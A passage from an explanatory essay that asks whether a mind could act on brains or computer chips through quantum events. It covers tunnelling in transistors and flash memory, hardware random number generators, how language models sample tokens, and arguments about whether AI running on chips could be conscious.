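The cockroach has to end up in exactly the same state in both cases, because any trace of which antenna it moved would destroy the interference, even without a collapse. De Barros and Oas estimate that about 10²⁰ atoms take part. Even if each atom's states in the two histories overlapped by all but one part in 10¹⁸, the interference would shrink by a factor of about 10⁴³. A living animal is also warm, so it constantly leaves traces in its surroundings. Cooling it to near absolute zero might solve that problem, but the cockroach would no longer move or, presumably, be conscious. De Barros and Oas conclude that nobody can falsify the hypothesis in practice.

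*The Dead-Alive Physicist experiment* (2020) disputes this. It considers a physicist in a superposition of alive and dead, and argues that collapse must occur independently of the physicist's consciousness. It concludes that Schrödinger's cat is already in a statistical mixture of dead and alive before anyone opens the box. But entanglement with the warm surroundings would produce a mixture whether or not collapse had occurred.

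De Barros and Oas's argument depends on consciousness needing a warm, living body. Chalmers and McQueen suggest that experiments with quantum computers could in principle test some versions of their theory. These computers can be cold and well isolated, so an experimenter might check whether superpositions collapse when the computer enters states that are conscious according to integrated information theory. If they did not collapse, that would be evidence against the combination of the two theories, but a defender of Chalmers and McQueen's theory could give up integrated information theory instead.

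### Testing for the mind's influence

A mind that controls the body should be easier to detect than one that only causes collapses, because it has to change what happens. Summhammer proposes looking for unexplained voltages. The most direct test of Beck and Eccles's proposal would be to count synaptic releases.

Experimenters can watch individual synapses in a living animal by making neurons produce proteins that glow in the presence of transmitter. They could compare a movement the animal starts by itself with the same movement triggered by an electrode. To detect a rise in release probability from 0.30 to 0.35 at five standard deviations, they would need about 4,400 impulses in each condition, roughly twice as many as if they had to measure only one of the probabilities. They would also need to record the calcium entering each terminal and control for chemicals such as serotonin. Beck and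 Eccles predict that some of the rise would remain after these corrections.

A negative result would be informative only if it were very precise. In the earlier example of 100 neurons with 1,000 active synapses each, a bias of 0.3 percentage points would add about 300 releases, twice the normal variation. A bias of 0.1 points would be too small to distinguish from that variation, and ruling it out would take about 10 million impulses in each condition. An experimenter recording from 1,000 synapses at ten impulses a second each could collect these in less than 20 minutes per condition. It would be harder to keep every other cause of release equal between conditions to within a tenth of a percentage point.

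Temperature and isotope experiments test a different part of the theory. If replacing hydrogen with deuterium at one site in the release machinery sharply reduced release while calcium entry stayed the same, this would be good evidence that a proton tunnels there. Isotopes would be less useful for testing Beck's proposal that an electron tunnels, so an experimenter would instead change the amino acids suspected of passing the electron on. A positive result in either experiment would support a quantum trigger, but not the claim that a mind uses it. Combining these experiments with a comparison of self-started and triggered movements would be more revealing. If the mind acts only through tunnelling, any unexplained difference between the two kinds of movement should disappear when the experimenter disables the tunnelling site and restores the normal release rate by other means, such as extra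 calcium.

The original version of Stapp's theory leaves the Born rule intact, so counting releases would not test it. It does predict that when questions come fast enough, doubling their rate should roughly double how long a template for action lasts. Testing this requires an independent measure of the rate of questioning, because inferring the rate from how long the template lasts would make the prediction impossible to refute. Stapp has not identified a brain signal that marks each question.

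Finding the quadratic start of the Zeno effect would not be enough either, because neurons that take time to tire could also make a pattern of activity unlikely to end in its first moments. The anti-Zeno effect, in which measurements that come too slowly speed up change, would be more distinctive. If the brain showed it, a little effort might make an intention less stable, while a lot of effort might make it more stable. Distraction or fatigue could produce a similar curve, so Stapp would have to say in advance at what rate of questioning this switch should occur.

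## Where do quantum events occur in digital chips?

Beck and Eccles's proposal requires an electron whose tunnelling determines whether a vesicle opens, and nobody has found such an electron at a synapse. Electrons are known to tunnel in digital chips, and engineers measure the resulting currents because this leakage wastes power and corrupts data. One can therefore estimate how often a single quantum event changes a bit.

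A chip computes mainly with transistors, which are electrical switches. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow through a silicon channel between two others, the source and the drain. The voltage at which the transistor turns on is its threshold voltage. A thin insulator keeps the gate's charge from escaping into the channel. In a typical logic circuit, a voltage near 0.7 volts stands for 1 and a voltage near zero for 0.

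### Leakage through the gate insulator

For decades the insulator was silicon dioxide. An electron in the silicon faces a barrier about 3.1 electronvolts high at the oxide. Inside the oxide it moves as if it had about 0.42 times its normal mass, which physicists call its effective mass. With these values, κ in the tunnelling formula is 5.85 per nanometre, and the chance of getting through on each attempt is:

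| Thickness of silicon dioxide (nanometres) | Chance per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2.0 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 8.0 | 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

Each extra 0.2 nanometres of insulator makes tunnelling about ten times rarer. The table leaves out the voltage across the insulator, which tilts the barrier and makes tunnelling somewhat easier.

Manufacturers kept thinning the oxide because a thinner layer gives the gate better control of the channel. According to *Study of Direct-Contact HfO2/Si Interfaces*, the power lost to tunnelling drew attention in the mid-1990s, when the oxide fell below 2 nanometres. The "90-nanometre" chips of the early 2000s had an oxide 1.2 nanometres thick, or five atoms according to *A Compact Model of Silicon-Based Nanowire Field Effect Transistor for Circuit Simulation* (2014).

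At that thickness and about 1 volt, the leakage is roughly 100 amperes per square centimetre. About 30 billion electrons per second leak through a gate measuring 50 by 100 nanometres, or ten in each cycle of a 3-gigahertz clock. Charging such a gate takes about 1,000 electrons, so losing one changes its voltage by about a millivolt, and the circuit that drives the gate quickly replaces the lost charge. The voltage would have to be off by hundreds of millivolts to cause an error in the next circuit. Tunnelling through the gate is therefore extremely common, but a single tunnelling electron practically never changes a computed bit.

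The industry reduced the leakage by changing the insulator. A gate controls the channel through its capacitance, which depends on the insulator's permittivity divided by its thickness. Hafnium oxide has a relative permittivity of about 20, compared with 3.9 for silicon dioxide, so it can be about five times as thick for the same capacitance. Ando (2012), in *Ultimate Scaling of High-κ Gate Dielectrics*, explains that a thin layer of silicon oxide remains under the hafnium oxide, and that the first commercial versions were electrically equivalent to about 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide. For example, 0.5 nanometres of silicon oxide under 2.6 nanometres of hafnium oxide would give this equivalence.

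The gain is smaller than the extra thickness suggests. For a given thickness, silicon dioxide let through the fewest electrons of the insulators compared in *Design, Modeling and Fabrication of Nanostructure Devices for Optoelectronic Applications* (2023), partly because electrons have a fairly large effective mass in it. With typical values for hafnium oxide (a barrier of 1.5 electronvolts and an effective mass 0.18 times that of a free electron), the combined layers let an electron through on about 3 attempts in a billion, which is still about 3,000 times less often than 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide does.

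### Tunnelling from source to drain

In a very short transistor, electrons can also tunnel through the channel while the transistor is off. Mehrotra, Kim and colleagues (2013) found in simulations that this tunnelling starts to seriously limit performance when the gate is shorter than 8 nanometres (*Engineering Nanowire n-MOSFETs at Lg < 8 nm*). They proposed straining the silicon or changing its crystal orientation to give the electrons a larger effective mass.

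If the channel of a switched-off transistor presents a barrier 0.5 electronvolts high, and electrons in it have an effective mass 0.19 times that of a free electron, heat carries an electron over the barrier on about 4 attempts in a billion, whatever the channel's length. An electron tunnels through the barrier on about 1 attempt in 100 billion when the channel is 8 nanometres long, but on about 6 in a billion when it is 6 nanometres long. Tunnelling therefore overtakes heat at a length of about 6 nanometres.

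Gates in commercial chips are still more than 10 nanometres long, and the "nanometre" names of recent manufacturing processes no longer describe this length. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* reports good performance from laboratory silicon transistors with gates as short as 6 nanometres. Even in these transistors, tunnelling adds to a leakage current of many electrons, and one electron more or less does not turn the transistor on.

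### Storing electrons in flash memory

Flash memory, which phones and solid-state drives use for storage, depends on tunnelling. Each cell is a transistor with an extra layer between the gate and the channel. This layer can hold electrons for years without power. The more electrons it holds, the higher the cell's threshold voltage, so a circuit can read the data by checking which gate voltages turn the transistor on.

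About 8 nanometres of oxide separates the storage layer from the channel. The table above shows that practically no electron would tunnel through this at rest. To write data, the chip applies a high voltage to the gate, typically more than 10 volts according to *Dielectric Engineering to Suppress Cell-to-Cell Programming Voltage Interference in 3D NAND Flash*. The electric field tilts the top of the barrier so steeply that an electron only has to tunnel through a thin triangle before it emerges inside the oxide, where the field sweeps it into the storage layer. This is Fowler–Nordheim tunnelling. The current per unit area is

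J = A F² exp(−B/F), where B = 4√(2m\*) Φ^(3/2) / (3ħe)

Here F is the electric field, Φ the barrier height, m\* the electron's effective mass and e its charge. A depends only weakly on the material. The exponential is the usual tunnelling formula applied to a triangular barrier.

With a barrier of 3.1 electronvolts and an effective mass of 0.42 electron masses, B is about 24 volts per nanometre. If 8 volts fall across the 8 nanometres of oxide, the electron has to tunnel only 3.1 nanometres, and its chance of getting through on each attempt rises from 10⁻⁴¹ to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. At 4 volts, the current is 100 billion times smaller, which is why a chip can read a cell at lower voltages without rewriting it.

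The two material values are uncertain. *The charge transport mechanism and electron trap nature in thermal oxide* (2016) uses a barrier of 2.9 electronvolts in strong fields and obtains an effective mass of 0.5 from measured currents. The effects of the lower barrier and the larger mass almost cancel, so B changes by only about 1%.

### How many electrons separate two stored values?

The smallest flat flash cells stored a bit with about 80 electrons. Manufacturers then began stacking cells vertically, which let them make each one larger. Spinelli, Malavena and colleagues (2021), in *Random Telegraph Noise in 3D NAND Flash Memories*, describe these cells as hollow cylinders 25 to 30 nanometres long. If a cylinder is 80 nanometres across and has 10 nanometres of insulation between its storage layer and the gate, each stored electron raises the cell's threshold voltage by about 7 millivolts.

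A cell that stores four bits must distinguish 16 levels. If these are spread over 6 volts, neighbouring levels are 0.4 volts apart, a difference of about 60 electrons. One electron can therefore change what the chip reads only if the cell is already at the boundary between two levels.

Electrons also leak out. Cells can keep their data for about ten years without power, but *Channel Modeling and Quantization Design for 3D NAND Flash Memory* notes that vertically stacked cells lose a large amount of charge within minutes of being written. Tunnelling straight through 8 nanometres of good oxide is far too rare to explain much leakage. A defect in the oxide makes crossing much easier because an electron can stop there partway. With a defect halfway across, each 4-nanometre step has a chance of about 5 × 10⁻²¹, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ for tunnelling the full 8 nanometres at once.

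Suppose a flash memory cell loses 30 electrons over ten years, or one every four months. A chip that stores a trillion bits, four per cell, has 250 billion cells, so it loses about 24,000 electrons a second. If 1 cell in 10,000 is so close to the boundary between two stored values that losing one more electron changes its reading, then two or three cells change their reading each second. Error correction normally hides this from the user. Single tunnelling events therefore change stored bits in flash memory, but they very rarely change the bits in any given cell.

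### One trapped electron can shift a transistor

A defect near the channel of a transistor can capture an electron and release it later. While the electron is trapped, its charge repels other electrons in the channel and raises the transistor's threshold voltage. As the defect captures and releases electrons, the current jumps back and forth between two values, which engineers call random telegraph noise. *Threshold Voltage Jitter due to Random Telegraph Noise* (2020) shows a recording of this noise from a single defect. More active defects produce more current levels. *One-by-one trap activation in silicon nanowire transistors* (2010) reports two-level and three-level signals in transistors at room temperature.

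If the effect of the trapped charge e spreads evenly over the channel, the threshold shifts by

δV ≈ e/(CWL)

where C is the gate's capacitance per unit area, W the width of the channel and L its length. For a modern transistor with a channel 50 nanometres wide and 20 long, and an insulator equivalent to 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide, the shift is about 5 millivolts. That reduces the small current near the threshold by about 15%, and the current of a transistor that is fully on by about 1%.

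The effect can be much larger because the current follows narrow paths between randomly placed charged atoms, and an electron trapped directly above such a path can almost block it. Spinelli and colleagues cite threshold shifts of up to 700 millivolts, and current changes of up to 60%, in flash cells from the 90-nanometre generation. If one electron's charge were spread evenly, it would have shifted the threshold of those cells by roughly 10 millivolts.

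Large shifts are rare. In vertically stacked cells, the share of cells that shift by more than ΔV falls roughly as exp(−ΔV/λ). If λ is 20 millivolts, about 1 cell in 150 shifts by more than 100 millivolts and 1 in 22,000 by more than 200. If levels are 400 millivolts apart, a shift of more than 200 millivolts could make the chip misread even a cell in the middle of its range. Trapping one electron can therefore change what a chip reads from a cell, and releasing it can change the reading back.

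*A novel and precise time domain description of MOSFET low frequency noise* (2010) explains that a transistor in a logic circuit takes longer to switch when it carries less current, so its signal may arrive too late. If a chain of 20 logic gates has to finish within one cycle of a 3-gigahertz clock, slowing one gate by 1% adds about 0.2 picoseconds, or 0.05% of the cycle. Designers normally leave a margin of several per cent, so a trapped electron would cause an error only in a chain that had almost no time to spare. It could then cause the same error repeatedly, because electrons stay trapped for microseconds to minutes, and a microsecond is 3,000 cycles.

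Of the events considered so far, this one most resembles Beck's electron-transfer trigger. An electron tunnels between the channel and the defect, and the atoms around the defect usually have to shift first, so the rate depends on temperature. The effect of a single transfer also lasts far longer than the transfer itself.

### Memory cells, heat and radiation

A processor keeps the data it is working on in static memory, where each cell is a latch made of two small amplifiers that keep each other in the same state. Heat makes the voltage in the latch fluctuate, typically by √(k_BT/C), where C is the latch's total capacitance. For 1 femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads), this is 2 millivolts. If flipping the cell takes a disturbance of 200 millivolts, the chance of finding one that large at any moment is about 10⁻²¹⁰⁰.

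The exponent grows with the square of the disturbance needed to flip a cell, so cells that run on very low voltages are much more prone to errors. Murphy, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation-Reliability Tradeoff for Stochastic CMOS Bits in Series*, calculated that the typical time between errors in low-voltage bits also grows exponentially with the square of the supply voltage. Linking several units in a chain so that neighbours correct one another made the bits more stable, but raising the voltage gave the same stability with less wasted energy.

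Radiation flips ordinary memory cells much more often than heat does. *A 65-nm Reliable 6T CMOS SRAM Cell with Minimum Size Transistors* (2024) lists two causes that operate even at sea level: neutrons produced by cosmic rays, and alpha particles from radioactive atoms in the chip's packaging. A 5-million-electronvolt alpha particle frees about 1.4 million electrons in silicon. A latch with a capacitance of 1 femtofarad at 0.7 volts holds the charge of only about 4,400 electrons, so a small fraction of the freed electrons is enough to flip it.

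*Trikarenos* (2024) reports a test of a chip in a neutron beam about 900 million times as intense as the natural neutron flux at ground level in New York. The chip's 2.6 million bits of static memory had 18,786 errors. At the natural flux of 20 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, each bit would flip about once in 530 million years. A processor with 100 megabytes of the same memory would have a flip about every eight months, and 10,000 such processors would have one or two an hour.

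On the textbook account, quantum chance determines when a radioactive atom decays and whether a passing neutron reacts with a silicon nucleus. These are the clearest cases in which one quantum event flips a stored bit. Error correction usually restores the bit.

### Circuits designed to amplify noise

Cryptography requires numbers that an attacker cannot predict, so many processors contain a hardware random number generator, a circuit that derives random bits from physical noise. This circuit must be sensitive to disturbances that the rest of the chip suppresses. The four common noise sources differ greatly in how much a single quantum event affects the output.

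Oscillator jitter comes from a ring of inverters, circuits that turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A ring with an odd number of inverters can never settle, so its voltage keeps switching. Noise makes each switch slightly early or late, and the errors accumulate. If the ring takes a nanosecond per cycle, give or take 2 picoseconds, its timing drifts by about half a cycle after 62,500 cycles, or 63 microseconds. Reading the ring at that interval gives a nearly unpredictable bit. A single extra electron might move one switch by 3 femtoseconds, which would change the bit about 6 times in a million.

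Statistical tests alone cannot establish that an oscillator is random. *Care and Feeding of SP800-90B* warns that combining a few oscillators with no jitter can produce a completely predictable output that still passes most tests. A designer therefore also needs a physical account of the noise. Müller (2026), in *CPU Time Jitter Based Non-Physical True Random Number Generator*, describes a different technique, which measures small variations in how long a processor takes to execute its instructions.

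The random number generator in Intel's processors uses a metastable circuit, a latch like the one in a memory cell. The generator repeatedly sets the latch to the balance point between 0 and 1, then releases it. Any small difference between its two sides then grows exponentially until the latch settles. With a capacitance of 1 femtofarad, thermal noise amounts to about 13 electrons. If the latch is otherwise balanced, one extra electron on one side would therefore change the result about 3% of the time. The latch can amplify that electron's 0.16 millivolts to half a volt in eight time constants, which might take less than a tenth of a nanosecond.

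No real latch is perfectly balanced, so a feedback circuit adjusts the latch after each bit. Electronic Design's *Understanding Intel's Ivy Bridge Random Number Generator* explains that each adjustment must be smaller than the thermal noise. If the latch were off balance by half the typical noise, one result would occur 69% of the time. If it were off by three times the typical noise, that result would occur 99.9% of the time, and the output would be nearly useless.

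It is debatable whether this thermal noise counts as quantum. At 10 gigahertz and room temperature, one quantum of electrical oscillation has less than 0.2% of the thermal energy k_BT, so classical theory predicts the size of the noise very well. Quantum mechanics still does not determine exactly how each electron scatters off the vibrating atoms, as with the colliding calcium ions in Stapp's argument. But the imbalance in the latch is the summed effect of very many such collisions.

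A diode under a strong reverse voltage is a third source. In a thin junction, electrons tunnel across and produce a fluctuating current. A current of 1 microamp carries about 6,200 electrons in a nanosecond, give or take 79, so one electron makes little difference unless the total is very close to the cut-off between 0 and 1. In a thicker junction, an electron can gain enough speed to knock others loose, which then free more. The timing of this avalanche can depend on the electron that started it.

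In a photon generator, one quantum event can determine a bit directly. A dim source sends single photons to a half-silvered mirror, and the bit depends on whether the detector behind the mirror or the one beside it responds. On the textbook account, nothing in the photon's earlier state fixes the result. But the detectors are imperfect. If one registers 20% of the photons that reach it and the other 22%, the two results occur 47.6% and 52.4% of the time, so even these bits need processing before use.

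### From raw noise to random numbers

Raw bits from any of these sources may be biased or correlated. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes the rules for handling this. *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Sonmez Turan, Barker and colleagues) covers the noise source and its tests, and *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025) covers how to combine that source with an algorithm.

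The standards measure unpredictability by min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely result. A fair bit has a min-entropy of 1. Intel (2023) gives 0.6 per raw bit for the source in some of its older server and desktop processors, so the best possible guess would be right about 66% of the time.

The raw bits first go through health tests. Intel's circuit checks them in blocks of 256 and records which of the last 256 blocks passed. If fewer than half passed, the generator stops supplying numbers until the quality recovers. The circuit also tests 65,536 bits at start-up, before the processor executes its first instruction.

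The next step is conditioning, which concentrates the unpredictability of many raw bits into fewer. Intel's conditioner uses the encryption algorithm AES to turn 512 raw bits into 128. With a min-entropy of 0.6 per raw bit, the input has a total of about 307, more than twice what the output needs. Changing a single raw bit would change about half the output bits. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, which documents an open design for security chips, also describes health tests followed by conditioning.

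The conditioned number then becomes the seed of a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands it into a sequence that looks random but is fixed by the seed. According to Intel (2025), each seed produces at most 511 blocks of 128 bits. Programs obtain the generator's output with an instruction called RDRAND. A second instruction, RDSEED, combines that output with a fresh conditioned number, so every number it supplies depends on new noise.

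A change in one raw bit can therefore affect many output bits. If it alters the seed, it changes about half of the 65,408 bits that the seed can produce. Later output changes too, because the standard algorithm mixes each new seed with what remains of the old state.

If one extra electron would change 3% of raw bits, as in the latch above, each block of 512 contains about 16 bits that one extra electron would have changed. Almost every seed would then have been different if one electron had been on the other side of the latch at the right moment. A larger capacitance would reduce the number, but even at 10 femtofarads each block would contain about five such bits. Intel gives a maximum output of 800 megabytes a second, which requires at least 98,000 seeds a second. At that speed, single electrons would affect the output tens of thousands of times a second.

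Between seedings, no new noise enters the pseudorandom generator. Cryptography Research's *Analysis of Intel's Ivy Bridge Digital Random Number Generator* (2012) notes that the output of such an algorithm depends only on the seed. Many programs use a software pseudorandom generator and seed it only once. With the Mersenne Twister, a popular algorithm, anyone who sees 624 successive outputs can calculate the rest. Once such a program has seeded its generator, a quantum event can change its random numbers only by causing a hardware error, such as a neutron flipping a bit in memory.

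## Could a mind act on a computer through these events?

For a mind to act on a chip as Beck and Eccles think it acts on a synapse, the chip needs an event whose result physics does not determine and which changes the computation. The event must also happen often enough for the mind to use it whenever it wants something. Most quantum events in a chip don't meet all these conditions. Electrons constantly leak through transistor gates without flipping any bits, and neutrons flip bits too rarely.

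Chips also prevent small influences from adding up as they would across many synapses. If a disturbance raises a logic gate's input from 0 to 0.05 volts, the gate still treats it as 0 and sends a clean signal to the next gate. A mind that shifted the inputs of a thousand gates in this way would not change the chip's output.

The hardware random number generator is the exception, because its designers built it to amplify noise. Even there, changing the number has little effect on the result in most uses. If a mind changed the random number that becomes an encryption key, for example, the message would still decrypt to the same text. The mind would need a program whose behaviour depends on which number the generator produces.

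### What could a mental measurement add to a memory cell?

In Stapp's theory, the mind's questions keep a brain state from drifting away, but a latch in static memory already holds its bit without help. A latch storing a 1 would keep storing it whether or not a mind repeatedly asked if the bit was 1. The latch's surroundings also constantly register its voltage, so the mind's question is redundant in the sense of Georgiev's dilemma about the pointer basis.

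A computer's main memory looks more promising, but a mind could slow the loss of a stored bit only by asking Stapp's repeated questions extremely fast. The memory stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip typically reads and rewrites every cell every 64 milliseconds. This resembles Stapp's questioning, but the cell keeps its value because an amplifier recharges it. Observing that the charge is still there would not replace the lost electrons. If electrons stay coherent for 10 femtoseconds, a question every nanosecond would reduce their rate of escape by about one part in 100,000.

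A processor also lacks the range of alternative states that Stapp's theory starts from, because its program and data normally determine its next state. A mind could change the result only by stopping a latch from switching when the circuit drives it, which an engineer would call a fault. Laskey's reducing agents need not be biological, but an agent in a chip would have the same limitation.

### How a language model chooses its words

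Chatbots run on language models, which do use random numbers in a way that affects what they write. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score zᵢ for every token it knows and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that has nothing to do with heat. A lower temperature favours the tokens with the highest scores. The program then draws a number u between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to accept a job, and only three first words are possible:

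| First word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | Range of u at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.0 | 54.7% | 70.5% | 0 to 0.547 |
| No | 1.5 | 33.1% | 26.0% | 0.547 to 0.878 |
| Perhaps | 0.5 | 12.2% | 3.5% | 0.878 to 1 |

At T = 1, a draw of 0.62 gives "No". The program adds this word to the text, recalculates the scores and draws again.

Entropic Science's *Double blind study comparing quantum random vs pseudo random LLM token sampling* explains that the draws normally come from a pseudorandom generator. The seed therefore fixes all of them, so a mind could influence the answer through a quantum event only before the first word, when the program sets the seed.

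The mind would then have to foresee the whole text. If it wanted a particular sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one half, about one seed in a million would produce that sentence. To find such a seed by calculation, the mind would have to work through about a million runs of the model before the computer began generating text. If the server generated its seed before the user typed anything, the mind would also have to foresee the user's question.

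The seed also limits what a mind could select. A 64-bit seed has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. If each token is a choice between two, there are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ possible texts of 500 tokens, so the seeds could produce only a tiny fraction of them for a given question.

A mind could not learn to control a computer by trial and error, as Stapp suggests it learns to control a brain, because learning requires that similar efforts have similar effects. Changing one bit of a seed gives an unrelated series of draws, and the same draws produce different sentences in answer to different questions. A dualist therefore cannot avoid the need for calculation by pointing out that people move their arms without knowing which synapses to use.

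### A fresh quantum number for every token

Some programmers have built systems that avoid this problem. *quantum-llama.cpp*, a modified version of a popular program for running language models, replaces the pseudorandom draws with numbers from online quantum generators. Its documentation suggests that consciousness might influence the text through these numbers. A mind would then have another opportunity to influence the text at each token, after the earlier words had been chosen.

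A mind's influence would depend on how the computer turns quantum events into the random number u. If single photons supply the binary digits of u directly, the first photon determines whether u is above or below one half. In the example, one result makes "Yes" certain and the other reduces its probability to 9%. Few synapses could have so large an effect on what a person says. Intel's generator scrambles its raw bits with an encryption algorithm, so biasing them toward 1 would not push u in any particular direction.

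This is the closest thing in ordinary computing to the site that Beck and Eccles wanted, and it raises the same problem with the Born rule. If a mind doubled the chance of "No" from 33.1% to 66.2%, an experimenter using the five-standard-deviation test would need about 50 answers to detect the change. Detecting a rise of one percentage point would take about 55,000 answers. This experiment would be much easier than one on a synapse, because the program can print the exact probability of every token.

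Amenti Labs' *QRNG Influence on LLM Outputs* describes an ongoing project to test whether a person's intention can bias such a system. It builds on earlier experiments in which people tried to influence random number generators. Those experiments reported small effects, but a later joint replication failed to reproduce them. A positive result would concern the person's mind and would not show that the computer had one. To look for a mind in the computer, an experimenter would need to know which outputs that mind would prefer. If it were assumed to prefer truth, for instance, the experimenter could check whether true statements appeared more often than the printed probabilities implied.

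### When the same question gets different answers

Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, where the program always takes the token with the highest score and ignores the random numbers. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He asked a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

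The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A busy server may have each core of its processor work through a whole sum, while a quieter one may split the sum between cores and combine the parts. The number of other people using the server can therefore change the last digits of a score, and occasionally which token scores highest.

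Small differences of this kind can grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the number and type of processors and how many questions they handled at once.

None of this variation comes from quantum events. Given the same set of requests, the server does the same sums in the same order and gets the same digits. He confirmed the explanation by rewriting the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the load. All 1,000 answers were then identical, for a total of a million tokens at 1,000 tokens each. With 95% confidence, anything changing tokens at random did so at a rate below about 3 in a million. The test would miss a mind that intervened in exactly the same way every time.

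The rounding makes the seed even less useful to a mind. The same seed and question may produce a different text when the server is busier, so the mind would also have to foresee the traffic.

### Does a computer without such a site lack a mind?

The program, the question, the random seed and the order of the arithmetic operations determine what an ordinary language model writes, unless the hardware makes an error. This alone does not show that the model has no mind. A materialist may think that the right computation would be a mind even without quantum chance, and an epiphenomenalist can hold that a chip has experiences that affect nothing.

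Interactionists can infer that no mind steers the text after seeding only if they think minds act solely through quantum events whose outcomes physical law leaves open. If minds can also make exceptions to physical law, as Mohrhoff allows, then a mind that can alter electromagnetic forces could push electrons in a transistor.

*A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022) defines free will as the ability to violate physics, and concludes that nothing in a deterministic world has it. But it argues that a deterministic robot, using a pseudorandom generator instead of chance, could still rightly believe it has free will, because computation takes time and the robot does not know what it will choose until it has worked out what to do. This explains why a machine might regard its options as open, but interactionists want the options to actually be open.

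### Kleiner and Ludwig's argument against conscious chips

Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, offer an argument meant to work for materialists as well as dualists. Their main premise is that consciousness is "dynamically relevant", meaning that a conscious system changes differently from how a theory without consciousness says it would. They illustrate this with a car, whose cornering depends on its load but not on the colour of its seats. They do not claim to prove the premise, but point out that experiments on consciousness seem to need it. If experience made no difference to what people report or to their brain recordings, we could learn nothing about it from either.

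They then consider how manufacturers make chips. Engineers check the design before production and the finished chip afterwards to ensure that it behaves as specified. They suppress anything that would make it deviate, including tunnelling through the gates. If consciousness must change what a system does, and a chip behaves only as specified, then no AI running on such a chip is conscious.

Consciousness might move a few electrons without changing any bits, which would leave a gap in the argument. Kleiner and Ludwig close this gap by assuming that whether an AI is conscious depends only on its computation. If a run in which consciousness moves some electrons has the same bits throughout as a run in which physics alone governs them, then the second run is conscious if the first is. But consciousness makes no difference in the second run, which contradicts the premise that consciousness makes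 a physical difference.

An interactionist has no reason to accept this assumption, and could say that a mind was present in the first run but not the second. For a dualist, then, the theorem leaves open whether a chip could be conscious, and shows only that a mind in a chip that met its specification could not affect the output.

Materialists can avoid the theorem's conclusion in a different way. Kleiner and Ludwig say that the global workspace theory implies dynamical relevance, because it holds that consciousness depends on a network that broadcasts information around the brain, and a brain with this network behaves differently from one without it. But their proof assumes that every theory it uses for comparison agrees with a single underlying theory, in practice quantum physics. If quantum physics correctly describes the whole brain, including this network, then consciousness does not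 make the brain depart from quantum physics, so it is not dynamically relevant in the sense the proof requires. This is true even though the network strongly affects behaviour. The theorem therefore applies mainly to views on which consciousness changes what physics would otherwise produce.

Kleiner and Ludwig also consider the objection that chips make errors. They think these errors are mostly random, while the effects of consciousness should be systematic. Beck and Eccles would reply that a mind acts by giving direction to events that look random. That reply is consistent, but engineers are most likely to notice and remove systematic errors. Kleiner and Ludwig say that if a chip followed a specification that included probabilities, consciousness could determine which results occurred but could not change the probabilities. They doubt that this would be enough. The Born rule places the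 same limit on a mind at a synapse.

They point out that the theorem implies that if an AI on an ordinary chip says it is conscious, it cannot be saying so because it is conscious. *On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) turns a similar idea into a test. By this test, a computer is probably not conscious if a simulation without any input from experience still produces the computer's statements about consciousness. A language model on a working chip would fail whatever it said, but the conclusion that it is probably not conscious again depends on the premise that consciousness must alter the physical process.

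*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies objections to digital consciousness by the level of detail at which they apply. Kleiner and Ludwig's objection applies to the hardware, whatever program the chip runs, so a better language model would not overcome it.

### Free will as the result of a quantum event

Federico Faggin, who designed the first commercial microprocessor, thinks that ordinary computers have neither consciousness nor free will. In an interview with Thought Economics, Faggin calls the microprocessor wholly deterministic and attributes the variety in AI's answers to its "probabilistic" parameters. This is wrong for language models, whose parameters are normally fixed after training. Most of the variety in their answers comes from the random draws used to choose each token.

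D'Ariano and Faggin (2020) set out the theory behind this view in *Hard Problem and Free Will*. They are panpsychists, who think consciousness is a basic feature of the world. In their theory, consciousness is a system's experience of its own information. They argue that this information must be quantum because experience is private, whereas anyone can in principle read and copy classical information without disturbing it. They define a will as free if outside observers cannot predict it, and not just because they lack knowledge. This definition excludes a pseudorandom generator, because anyone who knew the seed could predict its output. D'Ariano and Faggin identify the system's free choice with the result of a quantum measurement, which meets the definition.

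*Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness* (2025) likewise argues that classical physics leaves no genuine choices and quantum physics does.

The argument from privacy is weak. Someone who copied every detail of a classical brain would have a description of it, which is not the same as having its experiences. Experience could therefore remain private in a classical world.

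D'Ariano and Faggin avoid the conflict with the Born rule because, in their theory, a system's choices follow the usual probabilities. But those probabilities hold regardless of the system's reasons, so calling the results choices does not give it any more control over them. The theory also requires a conscious system to be in a pure quantum state, not entangled with anything else, and to hold each experience for about a second, but ions in a neuron become entangled with their surroundings almost immediately.

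Under D'Ariano and Faggin's theory, if a language model drew its random numbers from photons, the choice of each token would count as free, but it would belong to the photon. They say that systems form a single mind only if they interact in a quantum way. The model receives an ordinary number from the detector, so it would not be part of whatever mind had made the choice.

### Would a quantum computer be a better site?

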